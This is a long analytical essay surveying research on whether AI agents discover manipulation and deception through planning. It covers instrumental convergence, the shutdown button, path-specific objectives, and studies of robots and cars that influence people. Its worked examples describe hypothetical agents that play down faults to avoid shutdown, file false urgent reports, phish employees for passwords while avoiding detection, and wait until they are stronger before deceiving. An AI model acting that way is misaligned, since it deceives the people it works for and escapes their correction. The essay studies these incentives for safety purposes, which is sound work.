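Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, attacks the idea that some act "promotes" nearly every goal. It is natural to think that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely, but more likely than what? The answer can't be "than if the agent did nothing". Suppose a job applicant will get the job only if he sends no follow-up message at all. Doing nothing promotes his goal, yet it can't be more effective than doing nothing. After trying other baselines, Sharadin concludes that promotion is always a comparison between two acts:

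doing A rather than B promotes G if and only if P(G | A) > P(G | B)

This weakens claims that sound alarming. Whatever Brett wants, he will probably be more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison, but that is a reason to fear him only if he is likely to face that choice. Similarly, an agent with almost any goal does better with extreme resources than with none. This would be worrying in ordinary circumstances only if the agent also did better with extreme resources than with moderate ones, and for many goals it doesn't. For example, someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

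Sharadin adds that the argument can be adjusted for extreme levels of influence, and there it seems right. An agent that needs one permit has no use for control of the whole planning department. But manipulation doesn't have to be extreme. The approval example already compares steering with honest reporting, and steering raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9. That comparison is worrying, and it would hold in plenty of ordinary situations. It also meets Arbital's standard, since honest reporting is part of not-X and steering has to beat it.

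His proposed remedy applies to influence better than his objection does. He suggests that if every agent had a guaranteed basic income, the choice between extreme resources and none would rarely come up. The equivalent for influence is a reviewer who reliably approves sound projects when the agent reports on them honestly. If honesty succeeded with probability 0.85, steering would be worthwhile only for V above 12, which is beyond the original range. Agents with acceptable goals would have almost nothing to gain by deceiving such a reviewer. This remedy wouldn't help with an agent that wants something the reviewer should refuse.

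### What the power-seeking theorems cover

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate. The first is that certain things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve. The second is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. The third is that they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The first claim doesn't imply the second, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

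His main target is a set of theorems published in 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The theorems concern an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. Roughly, one state offers more options than another if, once the states have been relabelled, the paths leading out of it include a copy of every path leading out of the other. If any assignment of rewards to states is shuffled in every permitted way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the state with more options as favour the one with fewer. A shutdown state leads only back to itself, so most shuffled versions favour avoiding it.

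Thorstad makes three objections.

- The theorems concern avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. They don't show that an agent would seek to disempower anyone.
- Suppose designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent could enter but never leave, which he calls Dreamland. By the same theorem, most shuffled rewards would favour going there, where the agent might count sheep for ever. If a sensible agent would treat Dreamland much like shutdown, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.
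- Shuffled rewards aren't the agent's own. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers describes a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one.

The rooms and corridors in Turner and colleagues' work contain no people. A person matters there only if their decision determines whether the agent stays on, and even then the theorems can't be used to predict whether the agent would reason with that person, deceive them or lock them out. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends little on whether the objections to the theorems succeed. Much of Thorstad's case also concerns how much power an agent would seek, and an agent needs very little power to mislead one reviewer.

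The third objection does apply. If a developer builds an agent for which V is 1, the fact that most other values of V would have favoured steering doesn't affect how that agent behaves. The approval example can show which agents would steer, but not how many of them developers will build.

### Goals that people set

The 2021 participant's point about designers' goals is related, because those goals may count against manipulation. Thorstad's bank is an example of how that could work. We can put it into the approval example by supposing that the agent's goal itself treats a manipulative act as bad, by an amount h. Steering then pays only when

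0.3V > 0.6 + h

When h is 1.5, steering is worthwhile only if V is above 7, which is true for 30% of the goals in the original range. When h is 2.4, steering is never worthwhile.

Arbital concedes that an agent that wants to make paperclips without using superconductors won't use them. A claim of convergence implies that designers who want an agent to avoid X must deliberately make it that way. It is not a claim about every possible mind or a forecast of what developers will build. Yudkowsky and the participant disagree less about this logic than about how hard it is to make such an agent.

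The formula suggests two difficulties with the penalty. First, the value of approval can outweigh a fixed penalty. If h is 2.4 and approval comes to be worth 50, the agent still steers people, so designers would need a penalty that grows with the stakes or a rule with no exceptions. Second, the penalty applies only to what the goal defines as manipulation, which may not include telling only part of the truth.

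Thorstad is more hopeful, because language models seem to understand that people's goals come with unstated limits. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and explained why. This is weak evidence about manipulation, because a model's answer to a hypothetical question may not match what it would do as an agent, and giving everyone tumours is easier to recognise as wrong than most harmful shortcuts.

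Yudkowsky's second example shows a further problem with giving an agent the goal of doing what people want. The agent's success then depends on what they want. An agent that cares about following its instructions has a reason to influence which instructions it receives, unless its designers have ensured that it gains nothing by doing so.

### The shutdown button

One closely studied case is the shutdown problem, which Nate Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. In it, an agent should pursue its ordinary task until someone presses a button, then shut down safely. The agent should also do nothing to prevent or cause the press, but it could do either by, for example, influencing the person at the button.

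Suppose the agent has found a fault in its own work, and it expects 8 units of value if it keeps working and 1 if it shuts down. The person will press the shutdown button with probability 0.3 if the agent reports the fault plainly, and with probability 0.05 if it plays the fault down. The agent expects 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9 units from reporting the fault plainly and 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 1 = 7.65 from playing it down, so it plays the fault down.

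Making shutdown more attractive reverses the incentive, so the agent now gains by frightening the person into pressing the button. With shutdown worth 12, honesty has an expected value of 9.2, but an exaggerated report that gets the button pressed with probability 0.9 has an expected value of 11.6.

The incentive disappears only if both outcomes are worth the same to the agent. Designers could try to arrange this with a correction term, which gives the agent a reward on shutdown exactly equal to what it expected to gain by continuing. All three messages are then worth 8. But the agent then has no reason to hide the fault or report it, and if reporting takes any effort, it will stay silent. It also has no reason to keep the button working. And the correction covers only the button, so the agent may still gain by influencing whoever sets its budget.

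### Leaving the path out of the score

A more general method doesn't require any outcomes to be equally good. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call parts of the world delicate when it is hard to specify a reward for them and deliberate action on them can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Their agent gets no credit for anything it achieves through the delicate part. To score an action, designers estimate what the delicate part would have been like under some default action, then calculate the reward as if it were like that.

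In the simplest test, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. For the path-specific agent, the designers calculate the score as if the person were always on the path, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route for 1. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short route, because it can respond to changes it had no incentive to cause.

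The same method solves the approval example if we treat the reviewer's belief as delicate and the honest report as the default. The agent's score then assumes an approval probability of 0.6 whatever the agent sends. Honesty is worth 0.6V and steering is worth 0.6V − 0.6, so honesty is better however large V is, which a fixed penalty couldn't achieve.

The method's obvious drawback is the barging agent's loss of 9 points, which designers may be glad to accept, but others are less welcome. In the approval example, the agent also gets 0.6V for sending nothing, because its score assumes that the reviewer believes whatever an honest report would have led them to believe. If writing the report takes any effort, the agent does better by not sending one. The method removes the agent's reason to inform the reviewer along with its reason to deceive them, so designers would have to reward clear reporting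 in some way that doesn't depend on what the reviewer ends up believing. Byrnes's objection to an AI that doesn't care what people end up believing applies here too.

Designers also have to find every path. If they treat the reviewer's belief as delicate but forget the reviewer's fear of missing a deadline, the agent can still gain by applying pressure. They also need a good estimate of what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone generally can't provide this estimate beyond a single time step. Designers then need further assumptions or a simulation, and simulating people is hard.

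An agent may still change people after its incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. When users' preferences were treated as delicate, path-specific systems still changed them, but more slowly than ordinary systems did and with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift occurred even when the system chose articles at random. If the articles that a user finds most interesting also radicalise him, a system that only predicts his interests well will keep radicalising him, even though it gains nothing from the change.

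## How much an agent must know about people

The agent in the approval example knew exactly how the reviewer would respond to each message. Yudkowsky's "low resolution" premise is that a much cruder model of people is enough. The premise is easier to defend for discovering the strategy than for carrying it out, because an agent needs to know very little about people to work out that influencing them would help, but may need to know much more to succeed.

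### Incentive and skill

Consider three things an agent might know about the building inspector:

- His signature decides whether the project can start.
- What the agent sends him can change whether he signs.
- Messages about blame make him more likely to sign, and messages about the weather do not.

An agent that knows only that the inspector's signature matters will try to predict what he does and plan around it. If it also knows that its messages can change what he does, it can work out that sending one may be worthwhile. The incentive to influence him existed all along, but now the agent can recognise it. To influence him skilfully, it also has to know about blame, or about something else that works on him.

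An agent in this position has a reason to acquire the skill. Suppose the inspector signs with probability 0.5 if he hears nothing. The agent has two messages, A and B, and knows that one of them raises the probability to 0.9 while the other lowers it to 0.1, but not which is which. Sending either one gives an average of 0.5, so it gains nothing. But if all inspectors react alike, a single trial is very informative. If the first inspector signs after receiving A, the probability that A is the helpful message rises to 0.9, and A will work on the next inspector with probability

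0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If he refuses, the agent should switch to B, which then has the same 0.82 chance. On average the trial left the agent no worse off, though it would have done some harm if inspectors complained about odd messages. The second message is no longer a fully *de novo* strategy, because the agent has seen how an earlier one turned out, but the decision to experiment could still have come entirely from planning.

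### Cars that push in

Research on self-driving cars shows how much depends on knowing that one's own actions affect people. Traditionally, such a car predicts where other drivers will go and stays out of their way. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, instead had the car take account of how a driver would respond. It chooses its own actions u_R to maximise

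R_R( x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R) )

where x is the current state of the road, R_R is the car's reward, and u_H* is what the human driver will do if the car does u_R. To predict u_H*, the car assumes that the driver is also maximising a reward. The researchers estimated the driver's reward by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from what people do to what they seem to want. As *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* explains, the data for such models can come from people in a driving simulator.

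A car that treats another driver as a moving obstacle assumes that its own actions won't change what the driver does. It can plan to avoid a collision, but not to influence the driver. Sadigh and colleagues show that such a car plans conservatively and merges behind. When its model includes the driver's response, the car merges in front because it predicts that the driver will brake. It also blocks two lanes to make a driver move into a third, and backs up slightly at an intersection so that the other car goes first. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them as signals, and a user study suggested that they could change real people's behaviour as intended.

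The driver model covers a narrow range of behaviour and leaves out moods and beliefs about the car's intentions. Even simpler models can be enough in simulation. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) models a driver as little more than a preferred speed and a preferred distance from the car ahead. The self-driving car first finds out whether the driver behind wants to go faster. If so, it slows down beside a gap in the next lane until the driver moves over. A car that only watches never discovers that the driver wants to go faster, because a driver stuck behind it seems to want to travel at the same speed.

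Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, made probing part of the planning. Their car performs manoeuvres to reveal a driver's style or level of attention, and learns much more this way than by passive observation. This is a practical version of the trial with messages A and B.

All these cars influence people, but "manipulation" is probably too strong a word for it, because the driver can see the car in front and has good reason to brake. Cutting in might qualify under the pressure condition in Kenton and colleagues' definition, since it makes carrying on worse for the driver, but it doesn't create a false belief. The driving studies therefore support the claim that a planner with a coarse model of people will discover how to influence them, but they don't show that it will discover deception.

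### A robot that gives bad advice

Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, come closer to showing that. They simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot scans each site and tells the person whether to put on protective gear, which is heavy and slow to wear. The reward counts only lost time and injury. With their numbers, the costs at one site are:

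| | Gear | No gear |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

The person should therefore wear the gear if the chance of a threat is above about 47%.

The robot models the person as a trust level and a rule for responding to advice. Trust is α/(α + β), where α grows by 10 when the robot's advice turns out right and β grows by 20 when it turns out wrong. The person follows the advice with a probability equal to this trust. Guo and colleagues tried two rules for what the person does otherwise. Under the "reverse psychology" rule, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends. Under the "disuse" rule, the person ignores the robot and decides using an earlier, less accurate report about the site.

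Suppose trust is one third and the robot's scan puts the chance of a threat at 90%. The expected loss is then 59.9 if the person wears the gear and 99.6 if they don't. If the person follows reverse psychology, doing the opposite of advice they distrust, honest advice to wear the gear gets them to wear it only a third of the time, for an expected loss of 86. Advising against the gear gets them to wear it two thirds of the time and lowers the expected loss to 73, so the robot does better by recommending the opposite of the better action.

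Bad advice also makes later bad advice more effective. When the person finds the threat, trust falls from 0.33 to 0.29, so they will do the opposite of the next recommendation with probability 0.71. Under this rule, a very distrustful person is as predictable as a very trusting one. The robot has the least control when trust is 0.5, because the person is equally likely to follow a recommendation or do the opposite. Starting from α = β = 75, where trust is 0.5, one failure lowers trust by 0.06 and one success raises it by only 0.03. A robot can therefore gain control over a neutral person faster by lowering trust than by earning it, and Guo and colleagues found that the optimal policy does this.

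The disuse rule removes the advantage. Suppose the earlier report puts the danger at 60%, and a person who ignores the robot wears the gear with that probability. Honest advice now carries a penalty of 70, and false advice a penalty of 84. False advice can only do harm, because the person never responds by doing the opposite. The robot still has an incentive to influence trust, since it does better if the person listens, but it gains trust by being right. When Guo and colleagues reversed the assumption about whose information was better, the robot preferred low trust, so that the person would use their own judgement.

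Guo and colleagues also tried to correct the manipulative robot by giving it a bonus whenever its advice turned out right. The bonus at site k is 80/(1 + e^(0.5k)), which is about 30 at the first site and 0.04 at the last. With several sites still to search, the robot gives honest advice in most situations, even if trust starts slightly below neutral. At the last site it goes back to manipulating a distrustful person. They explain this by the lack of future interactions in which the robot could benefit from trust. Another reason is that the bonus of 0.04 is much smaller than the 44 or more that depends on whether the person wears the gear. A bonus that stayed large would probably work for longer, but it would reward the robot for something other than the team's safety.

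This is a small, clear example of what Yudkowsky described. The robot calculated its policy from the model, so it didn't need a manipulative act to succeed before including one in the policy. The reward also didn't depend on trust until the researchers added the bonus. The robot's behavior meets the definition suggested earlier, because the robot chooses its advice for the effect on what the person does, and the person acts on a misleading recommendation. Strangely, the robot does this for a goal they share. But it had only two possible messages to choose from, and the researchers had built into its model the assumption that distrustful people do the opposite of what they are told. No real people took part, so the study doesn't show whether many people behave that way around robots.

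### Learning which message works

Guo and colleagues gave the robot its response rule, but an agent can also learn one from records of what people do. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from earlier steps, to model how people choose. They then created artificial opponents that use such models to push a person's choices towards a target pattern.

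The opponents were tested on people in three tasks and steered them in all three. In the first, a bandit task, people choose repeatedly between options and learn from the rewards they receive. The software fetched the rewards from a separate system before each choice, so the opponent could set them as the game went on. Another task required people to hold back a response, and the third had them make decisions in a social exchange.

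This is evidence that predicting people's choices in a particular task can be enough to influence them, even without an explanation of why they choose as they do. It can't show that an agent would discover steering while pursuing another goal, because steering was the opponents' goal from the start. This kind of knowledge is also narrow, since a network that predicts which option someone will pick in a bandit task would not help an agent get a permit signed.

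### Manipulation the agent does not recognise

A coarse model can also leave out what distinguishes manipulation from ordinary help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the product. It treats the effect of the advertisements as evidence of what people wanted.

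The data alone won't correct this error, because the system can't infer what people want from what they do without assuming something about how rational they are. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, with a suitable assumption, any behaviour fits any goals. Someone who plays poker badly may be trying to win and failing, or trying to lose and succeeding. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, since a person who is rational about one goal is about as simple to describe as a person who is perfectly irrational about the opposite goal.

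They also define *overriding* someone's reward function. An agent does this by putting the person in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret, meaning that they do much worse by their real goals than they could have done. The definition covers manipulative advertising, propaganda and, at the extreme, coercive brain surgery. It is very broad because it has no neutral starting point, so an agent that merely fails to make somebody perfectly rational also counts as overriding that person's reward function.

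Even an agent trying to serve people can gain by doing this. Suppose it can leave a person alone or change them so that they pursue some new goal. It is nearly sure that their old goal would remain the real one, but it gives a small probability ε to the idea that the new goal would then be what they truly want. Leaving them alone is worth V(old goal). Changing them is worth

ε · V(new goal) + (1 − ε) · V(old goal, given the new behaviour)

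and the agent chooses the new goal. It will look for one that is very easy to satisfy and doesn't interfere much with the old one. Say ε is 0.01, the old goal is worth 10 if the agent leaves the person alone and 9.5 if it changes them, and the new goal is worth 100. Changing them is then worth 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.4, so the agent does it, though it is 99% sure that the person doesn't really want the result.

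If the person is less than fully rational, the agent doesn't even need this small doubt, because it could do better by making them pursue their real goal perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann admit that their framework doesn't yet capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination. An agent whose model has the same gap would represent overriding a person as an effective way to help them.

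Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, give a small example of an agent that has a crude model of a person and trusts it too much. The agent's goal is to do whichever of three options, numbered 0, 1 and 2, the person prefers. The person is equally likely to prefer any of them, and reports the preference to the agent. The agent can manipulate the person first, which distorts the report. In the agent's model, a manipulated person always names the option one above the one they prefer, or 0 if they prefer 2.

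The agent expects to undo this distortion. If the person prefers option 1, they will ask for 2. The agent then adds 2 to the number it hears and takes the remainder after dividing by 3, which gives 1 again. It manipulates the person because, if its model is right, manipulating and then decoding has an expected utility a little above ⅔, while leaving them alone and doing as they ask has exactly ⅔.

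Now suppose the manipulated person actually names the next option *down*. Someone who wants option 1 asks for 0, and the agent, using the same calculation, carries out option 2. It chooses wrongly for every preference, so the expected utility is −⅔, which is worse than the 0 the person would get if the agent shut down. Simple obedience still gets ⅔ with either kind of person.

How confident the agent must be in its model of a person before manipulating them depends on what it would gain. If successful manipulation were worth 0.8 and the model had probability p of being right, the agent would compare 0.8p − ⅔(1 − p) with ⅔, and would gain from manipulation only if p were above about 91%. An agent that was suitably unsure of a coarse model would usually leave the person alone. An agent whose model contains only one way for people to respond is dangerous because it cannot doubt that model.

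Someone who looked inside either agent for an aim to manipulate would find very little. One agent treats the behaviour it has caused as evidence of what people want. The other represents manipulation as a step that changes a number, which it can change back.

### Keeping the agent ignorant of people

If knowledge of people leads to manipulation, designers could try to limit that knowledge. *Arbital's Behaviorist genie* describes an AI whose designers have prevented it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved set of models allows. "Genie" here means an AI that pursues a series of limited goals given by its user. The protein-designing AGI that Yudkowsky described in the 2021 chat resembles a behaviorist genie.

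The proposal aims to avoid several problems by keeping an AI from modeling its programmers in detail. Such an AI would be worse at manipulating them, less likely to simulate a person so closely that the simulation was itself a person, and somewhat less able to improve itself. But it could still understand materials and technology extremely well, which is enough for some very important tasks, according to Arbital.

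Barring the AI from modelling people, however, would make it much less able to learn what they value or work out what an instruction means. Its designers would also have to recognise every attempt to model a person or anything that people partly affect, which includes most of a modern economy. They might review each new topic before allowing the AI to model it, but that would be unworkable if it proposed a new one every second. Arbital suggests an exception that would let the AI model the programmers' intentions well enough to follow them but not well enough to manipulate anyone, though nobody has shown where that line is.

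A commenter on the proposal doubts that it is worth pursuing yet. They would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for safety. They also find it hard to imagine an AI that its makers can control only until it starts thinking about people. If that happened, they would take it as a sign of something deeply wrong that would cause trouble in some other way.

The main weakness of limiting the detail in an agent's model of people is that this removes its skill at manipulation more readily than its incentive to manipulate. Two numbers were enough to represent the driver in the probing study, and Guo and colleagues represent a person as a trust level and a rule. Any approved models that let an AI work with people would probably include something this simple. To hide the incentive, designers would have to remove the knowledge that the AI's outputs affect people, as in the car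 that treats drivers as obstacles. An assistant without that knowledge would see no point in warning anyone, and it would still affect people without predicting how. Farquhar and colleagues' method, which excludes a causal path from the agent's score, avoids this particular problem because the agent can keep an accurate model.

A less detailed model of people can make manipulation more attractive to an agent. In the trust study, the robot manipulated the person when they were modelled as able only to obey or do the opposite, and stopped when they were modelled as having some judgement of their own. More detail won't always have this effect, since it may also reveal weaknesses that a coarse model misses. But there is no reason to expect the simplest model of people to make an agent most honest.

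An agent may also need to understand people to avoid manipulating them. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that requires the agent to keep its overseer *vigilant*, meaning that the overseer asks it to shut down whenever, given what they know, letting it continue would be worse. To follow that rule, the agent has to predict what the overseer knows and will ask for, and it has to know something about their values. If designers removed the agent's model of the overseer, it could not follow the rule.

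The proposal is even harder to apply to language models. They learn from text written by people, much of it about other people, and it is difficult to see how anyone could remove the coarse regularities in human behavior from that text and still train a useful assistant on it. Language models also learn a more detailed model of people than a coarse one, so for them the argument hardly depends on the premise that a coarse model suffices.

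### Crude attempts that fail

The participant's remark about wary people suggests an objection. If a coarse model produces only clumsy attempts, they will often fail, and somebody will notice. The trust study gives some support to this. Guo and colleagues ran each combination 10,000 times, with a robot that assumed one rule and a person who might follow the other. These are the average team scores when trust starts at one third and the robot's scans are accurate, with scores closer to zero being better:

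| The robot assumes | Person does the opposite | Person uses own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | −768 | −809 |
| Disuse | −878 | −711 |

A robot that assumes reverse psychology rather than disuse gains 110 points if the assumption is true and loses 98 if it is false, so it should assume reverse psychology only if it gives it a probability above about 47%. If the robot assumes reverse psychology, average trust falls to 0.22 by the end of the mission, compared with 0.48 if it assumes disuse. Guo and colleagues warn that people might stop using such a robot in the long run. The choice of assumption makes very little difference with people who start out trusting the robot.

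But a planner acts on the results it predicts, so it may try to manipulate people because a wrong model of them predicts success. The attempt can do damage even if it fails, as in Carey and Everitt's example. Some coarse regularities in human behavior are also very reliable. For example, drivers nearly always brake for a car that has just pulled in front of them.

An agent that can approach many people doesn't need a high success rate either. Suppose a clumsy message asking for a password works on 5% of employees and the agent needs only one. If it writes to 100 of them and their responses are independent, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. That assumes nobody raises the alarm. If each person who isn't fooled has a 10% chance of reporting the message, and one report stops the agent, then the probability of a success before the first report is

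0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.34

If only 1% of them report it, the figure is 0.84. So the objection can be strong, but its strength depends more on what people do about failed attempts than on how many attempts fail.

Limiting an agent's skill could give designers an early warning, because clumsy attempts to manipulate people can reveal a problem while the agent is still too weak to do much harm, as the participant expected. But designers get this warning only if the agent overrates its model of people or doesn't mind being caught. An agent that knows its model is poor may predict that an attempt would fail and be reported, and so wait until it has learned more.

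## How planning can produce a strategy never tried before

The robot in the trust study had only two pieces of advice to choose between, so it could hardly overlook the misleading one. An agent that writes its own messages has far more options, and nobody lists the manipulative ones for it. If Yudkowsky is right, it has to come up with a manipulative plan itself and predict that the plan would work without ever having seen it work, though this can take surprisingly little.

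### Three facts from the logs

Suppose an AI agent runs a machine that makes 1 unit an hour. An identical second machine stands idle, and only a technician can switch it on. The agent's objective is total output over the next 24 hours. It has learned three things, separately, from ordinary logs:

- Technicians answer reports marked "urgent" in 1 hour and other reports in 24.
- The technician who answers a report switches on the second machine.
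- With both machines running, output is 2 units an hour.

Every urgent report in the logs was true. The agent has never sent a false one, so it has never earned any reward for doing so.

Today nothing is wrong, and the agent compares two messages. If it files a routine report, the technician arrives just as the 24 hours end, by which time the first machine has made 24 units. If it marks the report urgent, the technician arrives after 1 hour, and output is 1 + 23 × 2 = 47. More generally, a technician who arrives after h hours brings the total to

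h + 2(24 − h) = 48 − h

The planner picks the false report unless its evaluation, the part that scores predicted outcomes, charges more than 23 for it.

This strategy is *de novo* because no log records a false report or connects the word "urgent" with output. The agent makes that connection by chaining its predictions that the "urgent" mark brings the technician sooner and that the technician brings the second machine. It doesn't need a concept of lying to do this.

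A better honest option would reduce the advantage of lying. Perhaps the agent could explain that nothing is wrong but that a second machine would double output, and this would bring a technician within 4 hours. That plan would yield 44 units, only 3 fewer than the lie, so a penalty of 4 units for lying would prevent the lie.

### Waiting for a lucky accident

A learner without a world model has to try things. Suppose the deception takes three particular messages in the right order, and the learner picks each message at random from 20. It gets the whole sequence right once in 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 episodes on average. The chance of even one success in 1,000 episodes is

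1 − (7,999/8,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.12

The agent would need about 5,500 episodes for an even chance of succeeding at least once, and about 24,000 for a 95% chance. Until it succeeds, there is no success to reinforce. Each failed episode also sends odd messages to a real technician, who would presumably complain long before the agent had run 5,000 episodes.

The planner can run all 8,000 sequences through its world model and send only the best one. Anyone who checks its record before it sends that sequence will find no failed attempts, because the planner has tried the sequences only in its model.

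Real learners do better than this because they seldom choose at random. If earlier training had made each of the right messages come up 30% of the time, the learner would get the sequence right about once in 37 episodes. A language model trained on many emails in which people exaggerate their problems might well start at that rate. Developers also often reward partial progress, which makes a long sequence much easier to learn. So researchers can't conclude that an agent planned a deception just because it found one quickly.

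A better test is to change one of the facts, for example by giving the agent a notice that technicians will now answer every report within an hour. Routine and urgent reports then both yield 47, so even a tiny penalty for lying makes a planner stop at once, while a learner that acts from habit keeps marking its reports urgent until new rewards change its habit.

### Skinner's creatures and Popper's

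Philosophers and psychologists drew this distinction for animals long before AI researchers needed it. *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (Dennett, 1994) describes a series of increasingly capable creatures. Skinnerian creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try one action after another until something works, and then favour that action. This works well as long as no early mistake kills them. Popperian creatures reject the worst options before acting. They are named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who said that this ability "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead".

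Dennett added that the weeding has to happen in some kind of inner environment that holds a lot of information about the outer one. Otherwise, the options that survive will be no better than the ones rejected. In an AI agent, the world model is this inner environment.

Edward Tolman's experiments on latent learning gave early evidence that animals store information they have no immediate use for. He and Charles Honzik let rats wander for days through a maze that had no food in it. Once the experimenters put food at the end, these rats soon made as few errors as rats that had found food there all along. They had evidently learned the layout without a food reward. In 1948 Tolman proposed that animals have "cognitive maps". In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2018) takes the view that the later discovery of "place cells" in the rat hippocampus vindicated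 the idea.

The factory agent uses its logs in much the same way, since it recorded response times before they were useful. But Tolman's rats had already walked the corridors they later ran down. Latent learning therefore shows that animals can learn without reward, but not that they can work out the result of something they have never done. Shortcuts are better evidence of that, because an animal that takes one is following a route it hasn't used before.

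Godfrey-Smith gives an even closer example, in which the wind shakes a branch and some fruit falls. One kind of creature that sees this learns to look for fruit when it is windy, while another realises that it could shake the branch itself. He calls the second kind Pearlian, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, because it reasons about what would happen if it intervened. A Skinnerian creature could also learn to shake branches, but only after shaking one by accident.

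Finding a new strategy by reasoning about its effects turns out to be hard. Alex Taylor and colleagues trained New Caledonian crows on a puzzle box that sometimes gave them food. The training should have revealed some new ways of manipulating the box to an animal that reasons about causes. Two-year-old children spotted these shortcuts, but the crows did not, though they repeated whatever had earned them food. Godfrey-Smith also thinks that Dennett sometimes defines Popperian creatures too broadly, by including any animal that uses information to filter which actions it tries. That definition would include even Pavlov's dogs. Godfrey-Smith requires that the animal be able to assess the consequences of an act internally. Similarly, an AI assistant that never sends pointless messages may have good habits without being able to compare predicted results.

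### When the logs mislead

The factory agent could make the opposite mistake to the crows, by assuming that it can cause something it has only observed. In its logs, every urgent report came with a real fault. Perhaps real faults also set off an alarm, and technicians hurry because of the alarm. Then marking a report urgent when there is no fault does nothing. In Pearl's notation, the agent has learned

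P(fast answer | urgent)

but its plan depends on

P(fast answer | do(urgent))

where "do" means that the agent sets the mark itself, whatever the state of the machine. If the mark and the alarm always occurred together, no amount of the same data will tell them apart.

The logs also contain no visit in which the technician found nothing wrong. He might switch on the second machine as usual. Or he might shut down the first one for inspection for the rest of the day, which leaves a total of 1 unit. If the agent gives probability q to the better outcome, it gains by lying only when

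47q + 1(1 − q) > 24

which means that q is above one half. An agent that took its logs at face value would set q close to 1. A more careful agent would notice that it had no records of such a visit.

Language models are better placed than the crows to predict the results of false alarms, because people have written a great deal about them and what happens to those who raise them. Dennett puts such creatures in a further category, Gregorian, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory. They think with tools that others have made, above all words. An agent of this kind can more reliably predict the result of an act it has never performed, because someone else has performed it and written about it.

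### What the search gets to see

*Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* (Dennett, 1975) begins with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that it takes two to invent anything. Valéry meant two parts of the same person, one that makes up combinations and one that recognises which are worth having. Dennett thought that some such process of generating and testing lies behind every improvement in behaviour. It follows that some kind of trial and error must have shaped the inner tester too, and critics of Yudkowsky can build on this (see "The case that strategies come from training").

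AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had two such parts. A neural network proposed likely moves, and a search looked at how the game might continue after each one. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move that astonished the commentators. It had estimated that a human player would choose that move about one time in ten thousand, but its search favoured the move anyway, and AlphaGo won the game.

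This shows that search can select an action that past experience makes unlikely. It is weaker evidence that an agent can find a strategy without reinforcement, because AlphaGo had also learned from games against itself, which helped it judge positions. Go also has exact rules, so AlphaGo could predict exactly how placing a stone would change the board, whereas technicians are harder to predict.

Proposals matter because a search can't examine everything. Programs like AlphaZero decide which option to simulate next by giving each one a score and taking the highest. With a constant left out, the score is

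Q + P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result predicted for the option so far, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. P is the probability the proposal network gives the option. N is the number of simulations run so far, and n is how many of them tried this option. The search therefore doesn't try an unlikely option until N is large.

Suppose the factory agent plans like this and can choose between an honest report and a false one. The honest report has a predicted result of 0.2. The false one would turn out to be worth 0.8, but it starts at 0 because the search hasn't examined it yet. If the network proposes the false report with probability 0.01, the search first examines it after about 580 simulations. If the probability is 0.001, it takes about 42,000. With a budget of 800 simulations, an agent with the higher probability finds the false report and one with the lower probability never examines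 it, although both have the same objective and world model.

This both supports and weakens Yudkowsky's argument. Training that makes manipulative ideas rare can keep a planner honest in practice, even when manipulation would serve it best. But the agent that missed the lie can find it by running more simulations. Its developers could test it thoroughly at 800 simulations and see nothing wrong, and a customer with more computing power could then run it at 50,000.

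### Harmless ways of thinking

*Deep Deceptiveness* (Soares, 2023) gives a more general argument that planning leads to deception. Soares wrote it after talking to researchers at large AI companies who thought they had a decent chance of simply training an AI not to be deceptive.

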